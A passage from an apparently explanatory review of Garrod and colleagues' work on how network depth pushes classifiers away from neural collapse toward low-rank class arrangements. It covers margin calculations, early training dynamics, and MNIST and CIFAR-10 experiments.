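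But the low-rank solution separates the classes less well than neural collapse does. Suppose ten class vectors of length 1 are spaced evenly on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and the score of one class on an example of another is the cosine of the angle between them. The margin is $1-\cos36°\approx0.191$. The matrix of scores has two nonzero singular values, both 5, and a Frobenius norm of 7.07, so the margin per unit of norm is 0.027. Under neural collapse it is $\tfrac13$, more than twelve times as large.

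When every layer has norm 1, the margin of the whole network is the product of the two factors. The table lists this margin for both arrangements and for the opposite pairs.

| Depth | Paper's $L$ | Collapse (rank 9) | Opposite pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0123 | 0.0200 | 0.0095 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0041 | 0.0089 | 0.0068 |
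| 6 | 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.000017 | 0.00016 | 0.0012 |

At depth 5, for example, collapse has a margin of $\tfrac13\cdot9^{-2}$ and the circle has a margin of $0.027\cdot2^{-2}$. The circle has a larger margin than collapse from depth 5 on ($L=4$ in the paper's count), and a larger margin than the pairs from depth 6 on. Arrangements of rank 3 or 4 may have even larger margins at some of these depths.

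When the scores are held at a fixed size, collapse has the largest margin at every depth. The deep low-rank solutions have a larger margin only relative to the size of the weights, because weights of the same size produce much larger scores in those solutions. Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading discrimination between classes for confidence.

In the limit of infinite depth, they prove that the evenly spaced circle is the global optimum for more than two classes. The proof covers only solutions in which the score matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, all examples of a class share one feature vector, and all feature vectors have equal length. It uses the same expansion as Jacot's work on finite depth, which compares solutions first by rank and then by the product of their singular values. Rank 1 is impossible here because all score vectors would be multiples of one fixed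 vector, and the largest entry of such a multiple can be in only two places, depending on the sign of the multiplier. (Jacot's rank-one fits avoid this problem because they are nonlinear.) Among rank-2 solutions, even spacing gives the smallest product of singular values.

The circle was already known to be the best arrangement for a shallow network two units wide. In 2023 Jiang and others coined the term "softmax codes" for the arrangements that replace collapse when the features have too few dimensions for it. Garrod and colleagues found that depth-5 networks that converged to rank $r$ had almost the same normalised margin as shallow networks of width $r$. Depth seems to act here like a limit on width, although the theorem covers only the infinite-depth case.

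In simulations with ten classes, the effective rank of the scores fell steadily as depth increased. Networks of depth 11 that reached rank 2 always had their classes evenly spaced on a circle. But Garrod and colleagues used a small weight penalty for the first 200,000 of 300,000 epochs to help these deeper runs converge, and they reported only runs that reached rank 2. These runs are good evidence about the shape of rank-2 solutions, but weak evidence that training without a penalty finds them.

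### Early growth and the effect of width

Since several local optima exist, the early phase of training helps decide which one the network reaches. Garrod and colleagues follow this phase exactly from a special balanced start, built from a Hadamard matrix (a square matrix of 1s and $-1$s with perpendicular rows), which requires $K$ to be a power of two. From this start the singular directions never change and only the singular values $a_i$ of the scores evolve. While they are small, and after rescaling,

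$$\frac{da_i}{dt}\approx a_i^{\,2-2/L}(1-a_i).$$

Arora and colleagues found the same exponent for matrix factorisation. At depth 2 it equals 1, so the singular values would all grow at the same relative rate, but the factor $1-a_i$ slows the larger ones. The singular values therefore move closer together, and equal singular values mean collapse. From depth 3 on, the larger ones grow faster in relative as well as absolute terms, so small initial differences widen.

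Collapse becomes a stable direction only when the average singular value, in the rescaled units, exceeds $1-2/L$, where $L$ is the depth. This threshold is zero at depth 2, 0.33 at depth 3 and 0.8 at depth 10. By the time the average exceeds it, the network may already be moving toward a low-rank solution.

How large a head start is enough can be calculated in one case with 16 classes. Let eight of the 15 singular values start at $\gamma$ and the other seven at a smaller value $\delta$, in a suitable order. If

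$$\frac{\gamma}{\delta}>\Big(\frac{16}{14}\Big)^{L/(L-2)},$$

the ratio keeps growing for ever and the network moves toward the opposite pairs. This takes a lead of 49% at depth 3 but only 18% at depth 10.

Large width works against this effect. Garrod and colleagues prove that with small random weights, in the limit of infinite width, the scores first move exactly in the direction of collapse. A fixed number of vectors stay nearly perpendicular when they pass through very wide random matrices, so the singular values for the class directions start almost equal. Training then has little difference to amplify before the scores are large enough for collapse to be stable. In simulations with ten classes at depth 4, wider networks ended with higher effective rank.

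In simulations from the Hadamard start, larger initial weights also led to higher final rank, presumably because the early phase was shorter. A deep network that is very wide or starts with large weights may therefore show little of the low-rank bias that its max-margin problem suggests.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Garrod and colleagues tested these predictions on a ResNet-20 followed by a fully connected ReLU head. They used no weight decay and batches of 10,000 images, and trained for 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. The networks reached about 100% training accuracy early on, so failed optimisation does not explain their ranks. They varied the head's depth from one to eight layers with the width fixed at 50 units, and its width from 50 to 200 units with the depth fixed at three layers. They trained five networks at each setting.

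With a one-layer head, the average scores of the ten classes had an effective rank of about 9, as collapse predicts. The rank fell as the head got deeper, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose with width. This is the most direct evidence so far that depth lowers the rank of trained ReLU classifiers without an explicit penalty, although the theory behind it uses a model with no ReLUs after the features.

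Across 45 of the MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to have worse test accuracy. Garrod and colleagues attribute this to low-rank solutions having smaller margins relative to the size of their scores. They also note exceptions, such as randomly initialised networks, which can have high effective rank and still generalise poorly. The comparison mixes heads of different depths and widths, which could affect accuracy in other ways.

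Huh and colleagues, by contrast, found that their lower-rank networks were more accurate. The two findings can both hold if lowering the rank hurts accuracy only when it falls below $K-1$, the rank of collapse. Features can lose variation within classes without bringing the classes closer together, but with fewer than $K-1$ dimensions the class means cannot all be as far apart as in collapse. Neither group tested this explanation.

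The dynamical results also depend heavily on the special initialization. A network with 16 classes that starts from it cannot fit the data with a rank below 4, so it cannot reach the rank-2 circle. Garrod and colleagues saw similar early growth from small random weights and with other numbers of classes, but they have no proof for those cases.

The model's layers and the added heads have no skip connections, although the ResNet-20 in the experiments does. This may be the most important omission for practice. Most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues first observed collapse had skip connections, and VGG, which has none, showed it most weakly. Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections may help explain why collapse is so common. They also cite a 2025 paper by Súkeník and others on deep ResNets and transformers trained with weight decay, in which collapse is again globally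 optimal.
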